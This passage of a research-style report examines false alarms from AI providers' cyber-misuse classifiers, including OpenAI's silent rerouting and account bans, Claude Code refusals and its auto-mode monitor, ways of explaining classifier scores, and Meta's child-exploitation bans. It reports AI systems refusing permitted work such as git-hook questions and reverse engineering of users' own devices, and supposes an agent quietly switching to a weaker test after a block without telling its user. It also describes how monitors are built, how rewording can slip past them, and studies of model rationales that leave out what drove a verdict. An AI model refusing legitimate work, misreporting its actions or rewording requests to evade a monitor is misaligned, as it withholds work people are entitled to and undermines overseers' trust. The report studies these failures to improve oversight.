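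Some of the rerouting may have been a malfunction. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. The commenter cited no source and did not say how many users were affected. If the claim is correct, OpenAI owed those users a different explanation than it owed people whose code actually scored above the threshold. The bug would not explain every case, though, since a user in the *Ask HN* thread reported that the rerouting had come back even after an identity check.

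Silent rerouting is harder to contest than a refusal because users may not know that a decision was made. They may blame the prompt for a weaker answer, or not notice and put worse code into a product. Another commenter in usefulposter's thread called it stealing, because customers were paying for a model they did not get. Vaughan adds a problem for firms that must document how they produce their software, since the model that wrote a piece of code may not be the one the firm selected.

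Users learned from the notices that a reroute had happened, and another planned change could help them see at least part of the reason. OpenAI's checks at first applied to whole accounts. According to Vaughan, after repeated flags, all of a user's requests went to the weaker model until the user passed the identity check or the restriction lapsed. OpenAI then announced that it would move to checks on individual requests "in most cases". If only the flagged request goes to the weaker model, users can also tell from the notice which request caused the reroute.

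A check on one request can miss an attack split into many innocent-looking steps, which may be why OpenAI did not promise to give up account-level checks entirely. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) still reported complaints about flags that carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after the user logged out and back in.

### How many people the classifiers wrongly flag

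OpenAI expected its measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", according to *Cyber Safety*. *Cybersecurity checks*, the OpenAI rules that applied in November 2026 to developers who build its models into their own software, says "only a small portion of traffic". Neither page gives a number, and both phrases include traffic from attackers as well as innocent users.

A classifier that flags a small share of all traffic can still flag a large share of one profession's work. Suppose that 2% of all requests come from people doing security work and that the classifier flags 0.5% of all requests. If nearly all the flags fall on that group, they affect about a quarter of its requests. The share of traffic affected is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. If 1% of requests are blocked, the blocks could be spread evenly across all users or could stop every request from 1% of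 them.

Separate error rates for ordinary and security-related prompts, like those Kramár and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, could help developers. The Gemini results cannot be assumed to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose classifiers and thresholds differ. The low flag rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's weapons classifiers cannot be assumed to apply to cyber-misuse classifiers either, because ordinary programmers seldom write anything that resembles a request for chemical weapons.

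OpenAI probably has its own estimates of how often its classifiers are wrong, since calibrating a classifier involves measuring this, separately for different kinds of work if possible. When it launched the checks in February, OpenAI warned that they might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". Nine months later, it still gives calibration as the reason legitimate work may be flagged. OpenAI could publish its error rates without telling an attacker which words or actions raise the score.

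### What a flagged developer learns today

Under the November rules, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most capable cyber models when suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds. The developer's software then receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The organisation's account setup determines what else the developer can work out.

| The organisation's set-up | What OpenAI may do | What the developer can infer |
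|---|---|---|
| No separate identifier for each end user | Cut off the whole organisation | Someone's traffic exceeded a threshold |
| A unique identifier for each end user | Cut off one user, after human review and warnings | Whose traffic it was |
| Zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI does not store the organisation's prompts and answers | Also reject individual requests | Which request it was |

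OpenAI therefore gives the most precise information to the customers about whom it stores the least. This is probably a side effect of keeping no conversations, since OpenAI cannot go back later to look for a pattern and has to act on each request as it arrives. Even with this information, the developer may not find the cause, because a programming agent sends long stretches of earlier work and whole files with each new instruction, and the classifier may have reacted to any part of them.

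The first row resembles what happened to Belo. OpenAI recommends identifiers to limit such disruption. It mentions human review and warnings only when it discusses cutting off a single user.

The suspension lasts seven days. Under the rules, developers who think it is a mistake and cannot wait should contact support, but they are not told what evidence would help or how soon support will answer. An answer on the sixth day would barely help, because the suspension would be almost over.

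Codex has separate safeguards. Besides the rerouting notice, Vaughan quotes a banner that reads "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk." The banner gives the category and shows that there was more than one flag, but it doesn't identify the flagged conversations, so the user has to guess which ones to review.

### Asking users to prove who they are

OpenAI's main remedy for a flagged developer is an identity check. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme grew out of an invitation-only pilot that OpenAI announced with GPT-5.2-Codex. In February 2026 the company opened it to individuals who verified their identity and to businesses that applied for their whole team. OpenAI describes it as an "identity and trust-based framework" in which classifiers block fewer requests from approved defenders.

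The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for authorised defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests. Approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product. Anyone who also needs Red must apply separately.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically on events such as saving a change. The reply was an error message stating that the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", with a link to the programme's application form and a suggestion to use an older Claude model. Helton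 applied and a few days later received approval for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities", which did not cover things like ransomware.

Helton's post is from April 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* gives the programme's start date as 6 October, which must be wrong unless it refers to a later rule change.

The error message was better than silent rerouting because Helton knew at once that Anthropic had blocked the request and what to do next. Neither the message nor Helton's account of the approval explains why a question about git hooks counted as a violation.

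Helton compares the programme to the checks that banks must carry out on their customers. A bank confirms each customer's identity, learns their normal activity and watches risky customers more closely. An operator would likewise want to know who is asking, because the same words are weaker evidence of misuse from a known security firm than from a new, anonymous account.

Exempting verified users can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 security-related requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 14% of the rest, close to the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That makes 900 correct flags and 13,860 false alarms, a precision of about 6%. If 60,000 of the harmless requests come from people who have verified their identity, and the operator stops flagging those requests, false alarms fall to 14% of the remaining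 39,000, or 5,460. As long as no attacker passes the identity check, the classifier still catches 900 malicious requests, and precision rises to about 14%.

An honest user who has not verified still faces a 14% risk on every security-related request. That user may even end up worse off, because the operator now has somewhat more reason to trust its flags and may penalise flagged users more harshly.

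Several groups are likely to remain outside these programs. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user complains that the check requires a government identity document and a video selfie. Some people lack the document, and others will not submit a face scan to write software. Security researchers often publish under pseudonyms, sometimes because their findings embarrass powerful companies. Employees need their employer's cooperation because OpenAI requires an administrator to approve and submit a business's application. Vaughan adds that approval for Blue typically takes several business days and that members also need a physical security key.

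The programme is even less suited to the user who was reorganising an interface, because that person was not doing security work and would have had no reason to apply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that joining "may not be a good fit for everyone" and gave this as its reason for moving to checks on individual requests.

According to Vaughan, some developers complained on GitHub that accounts getting false alarms had at times been blocked from the verification process. Problems can also continue after approval. OpenAI's help page for problems in Daybreak covers verification, model access and "unexpected cyber safety messages."

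Verification also does not prove what someone intends. A security professional with a valid passport can attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over a verified account, so OpenAI continues to apply its usage policies to approved members. Members get fewer interruptions in return for their personal documents, but if the classifier flags them again, they are no better able to tell what caused the flag.

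### The "cyber abuse" bans

Between June and November 2026, users reported that OpenAI had warned them or closed their accounts for "cyber abuse". The developer who started the thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* received only a warning, about a day after using Codex to help build an export tool that let authenticated users move account records between internal systems. The developer said the tool used only their company's own data and servers.

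The developer appealed and described the whole project. OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt or policy section at issue. When the developer wrote again, support treated the first answer as final. An OpenAI employee later replied in the thread that the request for clearer information about triggers was "useful feedback", but that there was no timeline for providing it.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter with the username tanwe describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security, where staff attack their clients' systems with permission. The résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work. OpenAI closed the account and rejected the appeal, writing, "We will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case."

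If the résumés triggered the flag, it looks like a clear mistake, because summarising a résumé that says someone has written exploits does not help anyone write one. But the recruiter, tanwe, was guessing about the trigger, as the export-tool developer was. The job postings, hiring records and prompts that tanwe offered OpenAI would help only if OpenAI had objected to the résumés. A staff member moved the case to a private support ticket and closed the thread, so the outcome is not public.

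The recruiter also believed that no human had read the appeal, because other users had received an identical sentence in unrelated cases, but a person who has studied a case can still send a standard reply. A very fast rejection is better evidence that no human read an appeal. In November, a user who said they had paid for ChatGPT for about four years complained that OpenAI had rejected one appeal within a few minutes and another in about one minute, according to *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. A reviewer could hardly read an account's conversations in a minute. But the timings are the user's own, and the report does not connect the ban with cyber abuse.

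In October, people who were reverse engineering their own devices (taking finished software apart to see how it works) began to complain. The news site 404 Media reported on the complaints on 10 November. According to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to have an AI agent read the built-in software of a television or camera. People used it to remove advertising and tracking, or to revive products their makers had abandoned.

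A Chinese-speaking user wrote on 12 October that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after it was used with this tool. On 23 October an X user named log4j, who had been working on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that had cost about $500. log4j said the account had been used only for reverse engineering on local equipment, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

That claim needs some care because log4j had earlier posted about gaining administrator control over a 2025 Samsung TV to find out what data it collected, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. People often gain such control over a locked device by exploiting a flaw in it, though log4j may have done that part without OpenAI's help. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the flag. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance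 Ads* points out that there is also no evidence that removing advertisements or trackers triggered any of the restrictions.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, answered the complaints on X on 26 October. He called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", wrote that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and added that a fix was coming. His two sentences gave users more information than the notices and appeal replies they had quoted, by explaining that the rule allowed their work and that the error was in the classifier's decision boundary.

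He did not say which blocks were accidental. Anyone wrongly banned could quote him in an appeal, but OpenAI had already told people in tanwe's position that it would not consider another appeal. A company that discovers a fault in its classifier after rejecting appeals would have to reopen those cases itself, much as Google did when it restored Antigravity users in bulk. By 10 November, OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them.

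### Two kinds of refusal in Claude Code

Claude users mostly reported refusals. According to Tom's Hardware, some complained in late October that Claude would not analyse a Windows crash report, remove unwanted software from a Samsung television or help security-review a game they said was their own. VPNLab.io knew of no bans, but Tom's Hardware mentions a Reddit user who claimed that Anthropic had suspended an account over reverse engineering and then reinstated it.

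Around the same time, Claude Code began refusing to recreate existing video games, and Anthropic quickly explained the change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) quotes a 30 October post by Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee. He wrote that the company had added two sentences to the standing instructions Claude Code gives its Opus 5.5 model, because using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks the usage policy. The change was not meant to affect work on original games, and he invited anyone whose own project Claude refused to send him the case.

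Osmani could explain that rule easily because someone at Anthropic had written it in two sentences. His statement did not cover the refusals to do reverse engineering, which a cyber classifier more likely caused. Users cannot always tell whether a rule or a classifier is responsible, since both stop the work. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, had been running checks without trouble on software he was developing until 31 October, when Claude began to refuse. He could only guess that Anthropic had added another rule.

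Matt Brown, a penetration tester who uses AI to examine devices, told 404 Media that every block on reverse engineering he had seen was in the "cyber" category. He thinks AI companies set strict filters because they are under pressure not to help criminal hackers. Brown complained that the rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", and he is buying hardware to run openly available models himself. Running models locally will spare him false alarms from OpenAI and Anthropic, but criminals can also do this to avoid the companies' monitors.

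## What a classifier can say about its own verdict

Classifiers that look for dangerous requests start from written rules. In some designs, the rules only shape the training examples, and the finished classifier outputs just a number. In others, a language model receives the rules with every request and can cite them.

Suppose a developer tells a programming agent, "Try a list of common passwords on the login form of our staging site, and check that it locks the account after five failures." A staging site is a private copy of an application, used for testing. She owns the application and the test account. A classifier for cyber misuse scores her request 0.93, and the operator blocks it because the threshold is 0.90.

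### A classifier that learns from examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system for catching requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category. These are translated and rephrased, and the classifiers learn to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

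One classifier takes the user's prompt as input. Another takes Claude's answer and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as that estimate exceeds a threshold.

The paper points out that anyone can read the constitution to understand how the classifiers are meant to behave. But a false alarm usually means the classifier did not behave as intended. If a similar constitution for cyber misuse permitted people to test their own software, the developer could quote it in an appeal, but she could not learn from it why her request scored 0.93.

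The 2026 successor, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, combines two scores. One comes from a probe, which averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger a flag. If the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the prompt and answer together to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

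These are raw scores, or logits, which a standard formula converts into values between 0 and 1. Suppose a cyber version of this system produced the developer's flag, with raw scores of 3.4 from the probe and 1.6 from the classifier. The weighted sum is 2.59, which converts to 0.93. The probe alone would have given 0.97, and the classifier alone 0.83, which is below the threshold.

A reviewer would benefit from knowing that the two disagreed. In tests on weapons-related content, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If the same were true of security requests, a flag that depended mainly on the probe would deserve a closer look. The developer would learn little from the two numbers, since neither refers to anything she wrote.

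### A model that reads the policy

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it released for anyone to download in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. The new models take the policy as input along with the content to check, so an operator who finds that a rule causes false alarms can edit the rule without retraining the models.

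OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and does not violate it, and a few short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", to reduce false positives, and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives the verdict in the format the operator has chosen, which can be a plain 0 or 1, the number of the rule, or a short rationale that cites the rules.

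In the fullest format, the classifier's output for the developer might list a violation of rule C2 and include the sentence "The user requests automated password guessing against a login form and gives no evidence of permission." It would omit the 0.93 score, because the guide's example format expresses confidence only with a word such as "high". She would still know which rule to dispute and which missing fact to supply.

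The user guide says the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. A plausible reason is that OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard, for reaching the same judgments as human experts. A model can earn that reward with a correct verdict and a poor reason.

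### A monitor that gives an agent its reasons

Claude Code normally asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a classifier gives or refuses permission instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that runs on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model.

Fixed rules first let through safe actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project. The classifier checks the rest in two stages. In the first, it is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. If it answers yes, it examines the same material again, this time told to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

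The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as deleting data irreversibly or sending it to an unknown service. Users can see and change the whole list, add exceptions and name servers that the classifier should trust. The people whom OpenAI flagged for cyber abuse did not have this access to the rules or control over them.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's own comments and the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision, but it can also remove the facts that show an action to be harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never named, and the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. If the agent reads in a project file that the developer owns the staging site, the classifier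 does not receive that information either.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. In the developer's case, the reason might be "This command sends repeated password attempts to a server outside the trusted environment." She could add the staging site to her trusted servers without appealing to Anthropic. But if the agent switches to a weaker test after the refusal without telling her, she may not realise there is anything to correct.

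### What the false-alarm figures count

| System and setting | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, early prototype | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Improved version, all four kinds of weapon | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
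| 2026 successor | Share of one month's live traffic flagged | 0.05% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No false-positive rate in OpenAI's technical report | – |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | Harmless actions blocked, from a test on 10,000 actions | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | Harmless actions blocked, from the same test | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, outside test | Harmless actions blocked in constructed scenarios | 19.8% |

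The prototype refused so much because Anthropic had put resistance to attack ahead of everything else. For the improved version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The same basic design can therefore block nearly half of all traffic or almost none of it. The improved method also produced more than four times as many refusals when its rules covered all four kinds of weapon instead of one.

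Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure covers all queries. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the actual false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, though it could be lower.

Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which makes the new design look more responsible for the improvement than it probably was. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the older design with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. Much of the rest of the improvement probably came from different thresholds, rules and training.

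OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are hard to convert into a risk for an individual user. The larger model was 46.3% accurate in an internal test, but OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy in the prompt correctly. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. If there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get about the same result.

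The same model had an F1 score of 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the share of violations that the model catches. The model's precision could have been as low as 66%, if it caught every violation, or as high as 100%, if it caught about 66% of them. Anywhere from none to about a third of its flags could therefore have been wrong.

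In *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught about 99% of harmful cyber examples. That detection rate doesn't show how often the model flags harmless examples, since a model that flagged everything would catch 100% of the harmful ones.

For auto mode, the results depend heavily on which actions the testers chose. Anthropic used 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and most of those actions were presumably routine. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an outside test with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 permissible actions. Fixed rules had let many of the others through, so the classifier blocked 31.9% of the 69 permissible actions that reached it. Claude Opus labeled the actions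 and people verified the labels, so some of these "false alarms" may be debatable.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 0.4% because the two tests used different kinds of action. The login form case is closer to the constructed scenarios.

Even a low false alarm rate per action can add up over a long session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a refusal. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10. Nobody can tell whether most of the refusals stopped something dangerous or nearly all were mistakes without checking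 them. This now affects many more people because, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans use auto mode by default.

Standard test sets can also understate how often a classifier raises false alarms on specialist work. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested several probes on mathematics problems, simple programming tasks, school science questions and general instructions. One probe, modelled on the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, flagged 0.08% of the queries. The report calls its figures "apparent" false-positive rates because nobody had fully checked that every item was harmless. A more important limitation for the developer is that test items such as mathematics problems are very different from trying passwords on a login form.

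### Getting a reason out of a score

When a classifier outputs only a score, engineers can produce a reason for it in several ways. The table shows four of them applied to the developer's request, with invented results.

| Method | Reason the developer would receive | Could she use it to contest the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | "Your request scored 0.93 for cyber misuse. The threshold is 0.90." | Hardly |
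| Marking passages | "The phrase 'a list of common passwords' raised the score most." | Partly: she can explain why she needed the list |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With 'five wrong passwords' instead of 'a list of common passwords', the score would have been 0.84." | Partly: she can argue that the difference should not matter |
| Nearest known example | "Your request resembles one we labelled harmful: 'Try these leaked passwords on this shop's customer accounts.'" | Yes: she can point to her own site and test account |
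| Rationale from a second model | "You asked for repeated password guesses and did not show that the site's owner had agreed." | Yes: she can prove that she owns the site |

**Marking passages**, also called attribution, shows which parts of a text affected the score. A simple version deletes one phrase at a time and reruns the classifier. If deleting "a list of common passwords" lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.74, while deleting "login form" lowers it only to 0.89, the password list mattered more. If deleting the part about locking the account raises the score to 0.95, that part had counted slightly in her favour.

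Deleting words to see how the score changes can mislead when phrases have an effect only in combination. "Passwords" and "login form" may each be harmless alone but raise the score sharply when they appear together. Deleting words can also leave an odd sentence unlike anything in the training data. When a classifier scores an answer token by token, the word at which the score crosses the threshold may be only the last of many that contributed, because the score at that point is a prediction about the complete answer based on everything so far.

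*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested this kind of explanation on a classifier that predicts the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts disagreed with the passages that the techniques picked out as reasons. The techniques may have failed to find what influenced the classifier, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on legally irrelevant text. An operator who gets a strange highlighted passage faces the same uncertainty, and should not dismiss the passage just because it makes no sense as a reason.

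The paper also compares language models' judgments of whether the passages were sufficient with one expert's. Agreement was mostly only fair, and the scores were unreliable because there were just 30 documents. Asking another model whether a highlighted passage makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone who knows the field.

**A counterfactual explanation** identifies the smallest change to a request that would bring its score below the threshold. If *s(x)* is the score for request *x*, the operator looks for the most similar request *x′* with *s(x′)* < 0.90. The operator can do this by running the classifier on altered requests, without understanding how it works internally. Anyone with access to the classifier can easily check the result by repeating the test.

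*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) used changes of this kind to study false alarms. A model without special training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless requests. When the researchers kept the sensitive words and changed only the phrasing that marked a request as an innocent inquiry, the model's estimated risk stayed above 0.88. Adding words about crime and punishment to neutral questions increased its false alarms by 84.2%, so the model was reacting largely to vocabulary. The paper's own trained system wrongly flagged only one of the 238 requests, which shows that a classifier does not have to be this sensitive to keywords.

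Many changes are usually possible, and the operator chooses which to report. "If you had written 'please', the score would have been 0.89" might be true, but it would give the developer no sensible way to change her work. A more natural change, such as trying only five wrong passwords, might still defeat her purpose, because it would test whether the account locks but not whether staff have chosen common passwords.

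A counterfactual explanation shows a flagged user how to reword her request so that it passes. If she does so, she accepts the classifier's boundary instead of contesting the flag. Her best use of the explanation would be to argue that both versions were equally harmless, so the system should not have treated them differently. It is better for the operator to test different wordings than for her to do it, because each new attempt could add another flag to her account.

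**Showing the nearest known example** means showing the developer the labelled examples that most resemble the flagged request. She can compare them with her own work to see what the operator meant by misuse. Operators may hesitate to show examples from real users for privacy reasons. That is less of a problem for a system like Constitutional Classifiers, where a language model wrote many of the training examples.

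The example may have had little to do with the score, however, because the search relies on a measure of similarity that may weigh features differently from the classifier. Showing only a harmful example is also one-sided. If the training data contains "Check that my login page locks after five wrong passwords", labelled harmless, the operator should show that as well. The developer could then ask why the classifier flagged her request as harmful.

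**A rationale from a second model** is the easiest explanation to read. The operator gives another language model the request, the policy and the verdict, and asks it to write a reason. The model can name a rule and identify a missing fact, which helps with an appeal. But it has no access to how the classifier arrived at its score of 0.93. If the score had come mostly from the word "staging", the second model might still have written the same sensible reason about the owner's permission.

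### Whether rationales reflect what drove the verdict

Researchers have tested whether a rationale is more reliable when the same model also produces the verdict, using language models that judge the quality of answers. They keep the answer the same and change a label that should make no difference, such as the answer's stated author. If the verdict changes, the label influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the rationale mentions the label.

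*The Silent Judge* (2025) ran this experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using settings that minimise random variation. The researchers varied the stated author of the answers (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) and the stated time of writing. Both affected the verdicts, but the rationales rarely mentioned either and typically cited the quality of the content instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures how often verdicts change when the researchers swap the labels and how often the justification mentions the label. Suppose an operator took 1,000 requests like the developer's, added "I am a student" to one copy of each and "I am a security consultant" to another, and got different verdicts for 120 pairs, or 12%. If the rationales mentioned the user's occupation in only six of those pairs, the rationales for the other 114 would have left out what changed the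 verdict.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do not solve the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their reasoning. A later study found that state-of-the-art reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

These experiments use planted cues, and most concern exam questions or the quality of answers. They show that a fluent rationale can leave out a cause, but not how often this happens when a model flags a request as cyber misuse. The stated reasons may still be true. A judge might prefer an answer both for its content and for its supposed author, and mention only the content.

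An additional difficulty with buying a closed model is that the operator may see only its final explanation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied one such model on human-rights cases and found that the provider charged for a substantial amount of hidden reasoning that it never returned. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can at least read the full written reasoning and notice when it refers to a rule that is not in the policy.

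Having other models check the explanation may not expose a mistake, because the models may share it. The same study found that language-model judges agreed with each other far more than with trained human annotators.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives more detailed evidence of this by testing whether a refused request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named. The test matters most when a request was refused on several grounds, because someone who fixes only one will be refused again. Three language-model judges rated 2,800 explanations of such refusals, written by 20 models, and the researchers compared the ratings with an exact check of the outcome.

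When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated advice that worked from advice that failed. Given one explanation of each kind, the rating would favour the one that worked about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly whether the changes would lead to approval, one judge, Luna, favoured the right explanation about 97% of the time. The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal, though the paper cautions that only the exact check can show which judges are good enough to answer it.

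An operator can check its own classifier in a similar way by changing the fact that a rationale names and running the request again. Suppose the developer receives the rationale about missing permission. The operator adds proof that she owns the site, and the score falls only from 0.93 to 0.92. The operator then replaces the list of common passwords with five wrong ones, and the score falls to 0.84. Missing permission was a reasonable concern, but it did not put her request over the threshold.

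This affects how the operator should handle her appeal. If the operator tells her that the problem is missing permission and she proves she has it, a reviewer who takes that reason seriously should lift the flag, whatever the classifier's new score. If the operator instead decides appeals by rerunning the classifier, she will score 0.92 and lose, even though she has fully answered the only objection anyone gave her.

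## Meta's child-exploitation bans and the Oversight Board's ruling

People whom a monitor accuses of sharing child-abuse images often don't know which picture, message or click the accusation is about. Many Instagram and Facebook users have made this complaint since 2025.

### Known images and new ones

An operator that finds child-abuse images by hash matching can explain a flag by pointing to the known file that the image matched, whereas a classifier for new images finds only a resemblance. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, 84% came from hash matching and 13% from the classifier. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor. Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254. It also does not publish how many reports of each kind were mistaken, so the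 figures do not show how reliable each method was.

A match is strong evidence that a file is illegal but weaker evidence that the account's owner uploaded it, since someone else may have broken into the account. An operator could tell the owner that a file uploaded on a certain date matched a known illegal one. An innocent owner could then check that date against the account's login history.

The New York Times reported in August 2022 that Google had closed a father's account over photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google's system had flagged the pictures as child-abuse material. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google kept the account closed. The pictures were new, so they could not have matched a list of known abuse images.

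The detector may have been right about what the photographs showed but wrong about why he took them, because it analyzed only the pictures, whereas the police could ask him. The police finding did not strictly oblige Google to restore the account, since a company may forbid pictures that the law allows. But if that was Google's reason, he was entitled to hear that his pictures broke a company rule regardless of their purpose, which is a much milder accusation than child abuse.

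Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has different rules for removing a picture and for disabling the account that shared it. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* quotes the published rules, under which Meta removes content that endangers children whatever the context or motive, and may also disable the account "unless it appears the intent was not malicious". Meta can therefore remove a picture based on the picture alone, but a ban requires some judgment about why the person shared it, which an image classifier does not provide.

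### What Meta told the people it banned

Tens of thousands of people complained over several months that Meta had banned them in error, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its child-exploitation rules.

The people in these news reports are not a random sample of banned users. Reporters could not see what Meta had flagged, and someone who had shared abuse images would also deny doing so. The restored accounts are better evidence of error, because Meta had access to its own records when it restored them.

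Meta notified a children's intensive-care nurse in California that her account, "or activity on it", did not follow its standards on "child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The notice named the rule, but the rule covers very different things, and "activity" could mean a post, a message or a like.

On 18 July, Meta changed its guidelines so that users could lose their accounts for liking or saving child-abuse content, according to *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025). The earlier version mentioned only restrictions on certain features. Someone who searches their own posts for the cause of a ban may therefore find nothing, even if Meta has a record of the like or save that triggered it.

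Other users could only guess why Meta had banned them. According to Boston 25, a great-grandmother in Massachusetts suspected a photograph of herself with her great-grandchild, and a restaurant owner suspected a video of her staff in which she had said "love these kids". If they were right, a detector probably misclassified an image in the first case and may have misclassified the words in the second. Meta would have to fix these faults in different ways, and neither woman could find out which had affected her.

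When a Maryland college student asked what she had done, Meta replied that it could not tell her for "privacy and security reasons", according to WMAR-2 News. Privacy can limit what Meta discloses if the flagged item is another family's photograph or if another user reported it. It is harder to see why privacy would prevent Meta from telling her whether the item was a post, a message or a like, and when she sent or clicked it.

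Meta often rejected appeals quickly. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* reports that a teacher in Chicago said Meta refused his within minutes. He and an IT analyst in New Jersey then signed up for Meta Verified, a paid service that promises direct support, but both said it did not help. The table shows what happened to some of the other users.

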